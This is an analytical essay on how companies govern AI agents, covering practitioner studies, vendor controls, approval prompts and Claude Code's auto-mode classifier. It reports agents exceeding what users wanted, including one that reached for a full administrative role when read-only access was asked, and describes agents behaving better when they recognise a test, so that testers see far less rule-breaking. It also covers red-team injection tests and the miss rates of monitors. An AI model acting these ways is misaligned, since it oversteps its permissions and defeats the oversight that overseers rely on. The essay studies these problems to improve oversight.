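Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, spending half an hour with each on three invented dilemmas. In one, a sales agent uses pushy but legal tactics, and complaints about it soar. Many participants reasoned from the law, company policy or business practice. Most rarely weighed values such as fairness and privacy against each other, which the researchers had expected them to do. One product manager made an explicitly ethical argument about the sales agent, but only because it matched the long-term interests of the company and its customers.

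The third dilemma, about a purchasing agent that has started to favour suppliers with lower emissions and so raises a customer's costs, comes closer to varying the framing. Participants answered first in their own job, then as an executive, and finally as a "global citizen". This could have shown whether the same person reasons differently in different roles, but the question changed along with the role, from handling one complaint to choosing a default setting to saying who should promote sustainability in AI generally. Everyone also answered in the same order, so any difference in their answers could come from the role, the question or the order.

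Most participants kept to one style of reasoning across the dilemmas, which is mild evidence against a large effect of framing. One product manager reasoned about ethics in eight of ten questions, and a new slogan might not change that manager's mind. But the sample is tiny, and sorting the answers took a lot of judgement. For example, the paper quotes an engineering manager to illustrate a focus on technical design, but elsewhere describes the same manager as staying focused on customers.

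### Arguing from profit

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In many, leaders resisted when staff asked for work that would cost money or delay a launch.

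Practitioners in many of the studies said that profit-based arguments were more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", much like symbolic adoption, and cite Lauren Edelman's work on discrimination law as a precedent. They think something similar may already be happening in responsible AI.

If the practitioners are right about cause and effect, the framing does harm by itself. But staff may argue from profit mainly at companies whose leaders care about nothing else, and those companies would comply superficially whatever argument they heard. Suppose that, regardless of the argument, indifferent companies properly adopt 20% of the controls their staff propose and committed companies adopt 60%. Staff make 100 proposals to each group, and argue from profit in 80 of those to indifferent companies and 20 of those to committed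 ones. Then 28% of the proposals that argue from profit are properly adopted, compared with 52% of the others. Arguing from profit appears to nearly halve the chance of adoption, even though it has no effect in this example.

The review also has evidence on the other side. Long-term business benefit was one of the main arguments practitioners used to win support from leaders, and presumably some of them kept using it because it worked. In several studies, teams invested more once customers asked for something specific. For example, work on explaining AI decisions gained support when managers saw that customers wanted it. Regulation also helped, even before it took effect. Customer demand and legal risk are both incentives, so these findings fit an explanation based on incentives better than one based on framing.

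Companies' practices have also improved, but this doesn't settle whether framing matters. Studies before 2023 often found that staff tested for bias only when somebody cared or a scandal broke. Later studies describe established procedures and dedicated jobs, but they sampled different people, which may explain part of the change. Most of the 161 studies also looked at older kinds of machine learning rather than focusing on generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia.

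### Who owns governance

If the framing works by moving governance to people who are rewarded for speed, surveys of who is responsible for governance should show that. In Corinium's *Innovation Leaders Are Taking the Helm on AI Governance*, 46% of companies named the chief innovation officer as a key stakeholder, and 10% gave responsibility to legal, compliance and risk teams. Corinium presents this as a shift, but a single survey can't show change over time. The two figures also measure different things, since a company can name its chief innovation officer as a key stakeholder and still leave the final decision to its lawyers.

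ModelOp (2025), which produced the survey with Corinium, sells governance software and promotes governance as an "engine to accelerate and scale innovation". The respondents were 100 senior AI and data leaders in North America. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and another software vendor, Credo AI, reports that 50% of AI governance professionals sit in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, based on a 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Each survey may largely reflect its sponsors' contacts, since AI leaders meet innovation chiefs and privacy professionals meet lawyers. Neither survey shows whether companies build different controls when different teams own governance.

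### An experiment that would separate the two

The evidence so far suggests that incentives mostly explain which controls companies build, and that the framing probably matters somewhat inside companies by affecting what staff propose and what they have to prove. This evidence can't show how much the framing matters, because most of it is what people told interviewers. Deng and colleagues counted only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed.

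Researchers could test whether the framing matters by giving managers an invented agent, a budget and a choice of the four controls described earlier: the register, the approval prompt, the permission limits and the test that blocks release. A random half of the managers would read a memo saying that governance exists to speed up launches, and the rest would read a memo of the same length saying that it exists to prevent harm. Within each group, the researchers would tell a random half that buyers will see only a list of controls, and the other half that an independent tester will publish how the agent performs.

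If the rival explanation is right, the memo should not affect managers' choices, but the news about the tester should affect them a lot. If the framing matters only where incentives are weak, the memo should change the choices of managers who expect a list but have little effect on those who expect a tester.

The researchers would need about 390 managers per memo to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who choose the test. They would need about four times as many managers, or roughly 3,100 in total, to have the same chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the memo's effect between the two kinds of market. The interview studies here had 11 to 25 participants each.

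Managers in such an experiment don't risk their own bonuses, so a trial inside a large company would be more convincing. The company could randomly assign each division one of two review forms. Teams would use one form to explain how each proposed control will speed the launch, and the other to explain what harm it will prevent and how anyone would know. Assigning forms by division would make teams less likely to compare them, but a clear answer would require many divisions. After a year, outside testers who don't know which form a team used would attack the products. The researchers would count successful attacks and releases held back, because serious incidents are too rare to compare. The company could also randomise whether the head of product or the head of risk signs the form, which may well matter more than its wording.

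## What is being built to oversee AI agents

Companies that deploy agents already choose which of these controls to buy, and a few large technology companies sell much of what is available. Sure lists what four of them offered by June 2026. Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails, which filters a model's inputs and outputs, and AgentCore, which includes an identity service, a gateway and monitoring for agents. Microsoft sells Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own accounts, and Agent 365, which includes a register. Google has an Agent Registry, an Agent Gateway, Agent Identity and a filter called Model Armor. IBM's watsonx.governance includes a map that links a company's AI systems to the policies, risks and regulations that apply to them.

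Suppose the company with the refund agent buys a full set of controls. The register lists the agent. The identity service gives the agent its own account, so an administrator can limit or cancel its access without affecting anyone else's. When the agent tries to issue a refund, the gateway checks the request against the company's rules and blocks it if it is over $100. A content filter checks the customer's message for known tricks for manipulating the agent, and the agent's reply for sensitive data such as card numbers. A log records each step, and a dashboard turns the log into charts. The company can also make the agent wait for a person to click an approval prompt before it takes certain actions.

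| Control | Can a buyer see it? | Cost | Delay to release | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Yes | Low | None | Little until someone acts on it |
| Agent identity | Yes | Low | Hours or days | Little alone, but other controls need it |
| Permission gateway | Yes, but not whether its rules are good | Moderate, since someone has to write the rules | Days | A lot, where a rule can describe the harm |
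| Content filter | Yes | Low | None | Some |
| Logs and dashboards | Yes | Low to moderate | None | Little unless someone reads them in time |
| Approval prompts | Yes | Low to build, high in staff time | None | Depends on how carefully people read |

The entries are rough judgements from how each product works, because nobody seems to have measured how much harm most of them prevent.

Specialist governance platforms offer a similar list. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, reviewed ten commercial products before building a cheaper tool of their own. VerifyWise charged $799 a month and Collibra $170,000 a year. All ten products had a register, nine had risk assessments, and seven had questionnaires or similar checks for particular laws and standards. Eight also tested models automatically, for example for accuracy or fairness, so vendors can sell testing that software can do quickly. None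 of these features replaces having outsiders spend three weeks attacking one particular agent.

Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst's review of 46 vendors and product families based on public documents, warns buyers that a product can list AI across a whole company but control only some of that AI. Frontier also counts "faster approval" among the benefits of governance, so even a critic of AI registers presents governance as an aid to innovation.

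Logs have a similar weakness. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey by EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, which found that 38% of organisations monitored their AI traffic from end to end and 17% monitored what agents sent to each other. Both sponsors have an interest in selling assurance, so they gain if the gap in monitoring looks large.

### Permission limits

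If the selection argument is right, companies will neglect permission limits because buyers can't see them. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell agent identities and gateways, which is evidence against this. These products probably sell because the company that buys a gateway uses it itself and bears part of the loss if its agent goes wrong. That company's customers still can't tell whether the gateway's rules are any good.

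Permission limits also fit the weak claim, since a company can reasonably release a tightly limited agent sooner than an unlimited one.

Breach data are weak evidence for such limits. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite an IBM finding that 92% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls. If 92% of organisations without breaches also lacked them, the figure would be no evidence that the controls work.

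The main limit on permissions is what they can express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates how many of the security rules that developers write in plain English for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could be enforced by its built-in permission settings. An automated count put the share at 16.6%, and a hand-checked sample of 180 rules suggests that the true share is well below that. A setting can block a particular command, for example, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't inspect what a file contains. Similarly, it is easy to write a permission that caps the refund agent at $100, but hard to write one for "don't refund people who are lying".

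### Approval prompts

Companies often fill that gap by asking a person. Claude Code, which writes and runs software on a user's computer, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. When Anthropic launched an alternative in March 2026, it reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

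A 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove that users weren't reading them, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, so they were willing to say no when a question seemed worth their time.

To find out how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

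Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Having a person check every command as well would have raised the total only to 943, because people caught just six that the reviewer allowed.

The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. But to match the software, a developer would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. Other data suggest that people tire of prompts at work. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

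Experienced Claude Code users also seem to oversee it differently from new users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let Claude run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's notes on the study put the figure above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They appear to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble, which may be a sensible use of their attention.

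Anthropic interpreted the trend as growing trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints the company's caveat that Claude Code asked about everything by default, so some of the change may just be people eventually adjusting their settings. Users who disliked the product may also have left long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

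### What Anthropic built instead

Claude's auto mode hands most approvals to software. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, and so do edits inside the project folder, which users can review later. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow the action. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check that tends to block when in doubt, then reasons more carefully about any action that check flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to allow an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude has to ask the user.

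Anthropic tested the first version of the classifier on 10,000 real commands from its own staff, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

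Auto mode also did better than manual approval in real use, though this comparison is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manual approval sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in what they were working on. Anthropic also compared only flagged sessions, so auto mode would look safer if its harmless sessions were flagged more often.

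Outside firms have also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. Auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, planted malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. With auto mode on, none of its 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models with no safeguards on, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, and the result is not strong evidence for auto mode.

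For people who were approving almost everything, auto mode is a better control as well as a more convenient one. In the experiment, people let through 86% of dangerous commands, while the classifier let through 11%. Claude also works for longer without interruption in auto mode, so it may attempt more dangerous commands, but it would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through.

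Someone who reads every command carefully may do better without auto mode. Anthropic accepts this, calling the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for such users, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Perhaps few users now choose deliberately whether to use it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions such as a configuration for health data.

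This case doesn't fit the selection argument well. An approval prompt is a highly visible control, and Anthropic replaced it with one that users rarely notice. But the new control is also faster. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although this may be because keener users switched first. The case supports the weak claim, but it leaves open whether Anthropic would have replaced the prompts if the better control had been slower. OpenAI has made a similar change. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes an Auto-review setting in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that passes approvals to a separate reviewer agent.

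### What customers can verify

A company that buys a model from Anthropic or OpenAI mostly has to trust the vendor's account of what it is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes twenty ways to govern AI systems while they are in use and compares them with what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. Seven are forms of verification, which help an outsider check that a record or claim is true.

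| Form of verification | What the four vendors offered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from secure hardware that a given program ran | Google and Amazon rent suitable hardware | None of the four extends it to its main model service |
| Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer | Nothing | Proofs are far too slow for large models |
| Certificate attached to each answer | Nothing | Only research prototypes exist |
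| Signatures on reasoning or tool calls | Anthropic and Google | Outsiders can't use them to verify where a call came from |
| Reports of safety or capability tests | Amazon, Google and OpenAI | Nobody signs the results or checks them independently |
| Citations of sources | All four | The model writes the citations itself |
| Readable reasoning | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in different forms | The text may not reflect how the model reached its answer |

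The vendors offer the forms that are easy to add, and none of these provides independent proof of which model is running. After a three-week test, the company with the refund agent would have a result for the model it tested, but it couldn't prove that the vendor hadn't changed the model since. However, the missing forms are also the hardest to build, and Ansari puts two of them five to ten years away. Secure hardware is the exception, because the technology already exists and vendors have chosen not to connect it to their model services.

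Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty methods have a commercial basis, meaning that at least one large vendor already runs the underlying technology. But the methods offer less protection against stronger opponents. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty as adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable one, and none against a state that runs its own systems. These are mostly one person's ratings, though a second rater checked seven of the readiness scores and agreed exactly on five.

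### Containment and a reliable halt

Containment means running an agent where it can't reach anything important. Ansari found that only OpenAI supplied developers with a ready-made isolated environment, while the other three mostly left customers to build their own. That slightly understates what exists, since Claude Code comes with one too. But Anthropic describes its version as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new task, and it stops isolating the agent once the agent needs the internet. Containment is hard to sell because it limits an agent's access to other systems, and that access is largely what makes an agent worth buying. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments.

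Vendors' off-switches are mostly account controls. A vendor can slow a customer's access, suspend it, or retire a model after giving notice. If a vendor suspended the refund company's account, neither the refund agent nor the company's other agents on that account could get their next step from the model, and refunds already paid would not be reversed. A company that wants to stop one agent quickly has to use that agent's own identity or gateway, which is another reason to buy identity and gateway products.

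Someone also needs the authority to use the switch. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2026 report by the audit firm Schellman, in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer. They add that this person often can't halt a deployment.

### Tests before release and before purchase

Very few developers publish tests of their agents. For the latest AI Agent Index, which covers products up to the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues looked for 240 pieces of safety information about 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. Many developers test the model inside an agent instead, but a model that only answers questions can't pay out a refund, so its results may be of little use in judging an agent that can.

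The AI Agent Index also reports that business agents are at level 1 or 2 on its five-level scale of independence while someone is building them, and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. Tests run during the design stage may therefore cover a much more closely supervised system than the one customers use.

Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but they commented substantively on only four of the 30. A University of Cambridge summary of the project contrasts the missing safety information with how much developers publish about their agents' abilities. The selection argument implies such a gap if buyers ask about abilities more than safety.

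Large buyers can ask for information that isn't public, but they may not get the right kind of evidence. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank compared ten agent platforms. A panel of staff watched live demonstrations and scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including planning, memory, ease of use and how well its behaviour could be explained. The bank helped the vendors prepare, did no adversarial testing, and used the vendors' own figures for cost and speed.

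The platforms fell into three clear groups, but the nine scores moved together suspiciously closely. The researchers measured this with Cronbach's alpha,

*α* = *k*/(*k* − 1) · (1 − Σ*σᵢ*²/*σ_T*²),

where *k* is the number of qualities, *σᵢ*² the variance of the scores on each quality, and *σ_T*² the variance of the totals. If the qualities were unrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the separate variances, and alpha would be zero. In the bank's data the separate variances add up to about 26 and the variance of the totals is about 198, so alpha is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1.

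Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid interpret this as a halo effect, in which a good demonstration raised every score. Rich, experienced vendors may instead be better at nearly everything. The ease-of-use scores are some evidence against that, because they followed the totals much less closely than the other eight did. Ease of use is also the easiest quality to judge from a demonstration. For the other qualities, the panel may have had little besides its general impression to base scores on.

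The researchers propose that buyers start with pass-or-fail tests, such as whether the platform enforces permissions correctly, keeps a complete log and resists malicious instructions. Buyers would reject a platform that failed any test, however well it scored elsewhere. The bank hadn't run these tests. If a global bank with its own innovation laboratory chose between platforms based on demonstrations, smaller buyers probably aren't doing better.

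### Controls at companies that had breaches

IBM's 2026 report on the cost of data breaches suggests that some companies are dropping controls on AI. As Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi summarise it, the report covers 602 organisations and finds that five of the six governance controls IBM also measured in 2025 have become less common. The share of organisations that required approval from the IT department before deploying AI tools fell from 45% to 38%.

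The selection argument predicts a decline in approval requirements, because they are gates. But the seven-point fall may be due to chance, depending on which organisations IBM asked. Chance would rarely produce a fall that large if IBM put the question to all 602 organisations, and to about as many the year before. It easily could if IBM asked only those with an AI governance policy, because fewer than 200 organisations would then have answered in 2026.

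The rest of the report fits the selection argument badly. Among the breached organisations, 68% had no AI governance policy. A written policy is one of the cheapest and most visible controls, so most companies should have one if they were mainly collecting controls for show. A simpler explanation is that staff adopted AI faster than their companies wrote rules for it. The pressure to look safe is probably strongest on companies that sell to large businesses, and many of IBM's respondents may never have received a questionnaire about AI.

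### What carries over from the cloud

Several lessons from cloud security apply to agents with little change. Approval prompts, like phishing training, fail when people are too busy to stay attentive, while permission limits don't depend on attention. The practice of companies paying for their own assessments has also carried over. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs tests and published the results itself, so a reader can't know whether it would have published bad ones.

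Periodic audits work less well for AI agents than for conventional software. If a cloud company's software closes former employees' accounts today, it will probably do so tomorrow, but an agent can handle the same request differently each time. An agent that completes a task correctly 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰), so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence that it is reliable.

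Agents can also do harm without an attacker. A storage service usually leaks data because someone broke in or chose the wrong setting. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to use a role with full administrative control, though nobody had tricked it. Auto mode blocked the attempt, whereas a log would only have recorded it. Detecting a problem the next morning was often good enough for a slow intrusion but is much less useful when an agent can delete a database in seconds.

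Some vendors are trying to make the models themselves accept control. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above finishing a task. According to THE Journal, an education technology magazine, the models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is evidence that sellers don't always put speed first, because a model that follows the code will sometimes leave a customer's work undone. But Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training. A published code is also a visible control that is easy to produce, and someone would have to test the models to find out whether they obey it.

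An agent may recognise that test and behave better than usual, a problem that cloud auditors don't face. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests out of five. Testers would see it break the rule in only 2% of tests. They can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic and monitoring the agent after release. Permission limits largely avoid it, since an agent without payroll credentials can't use them whether or not it recognises a test.
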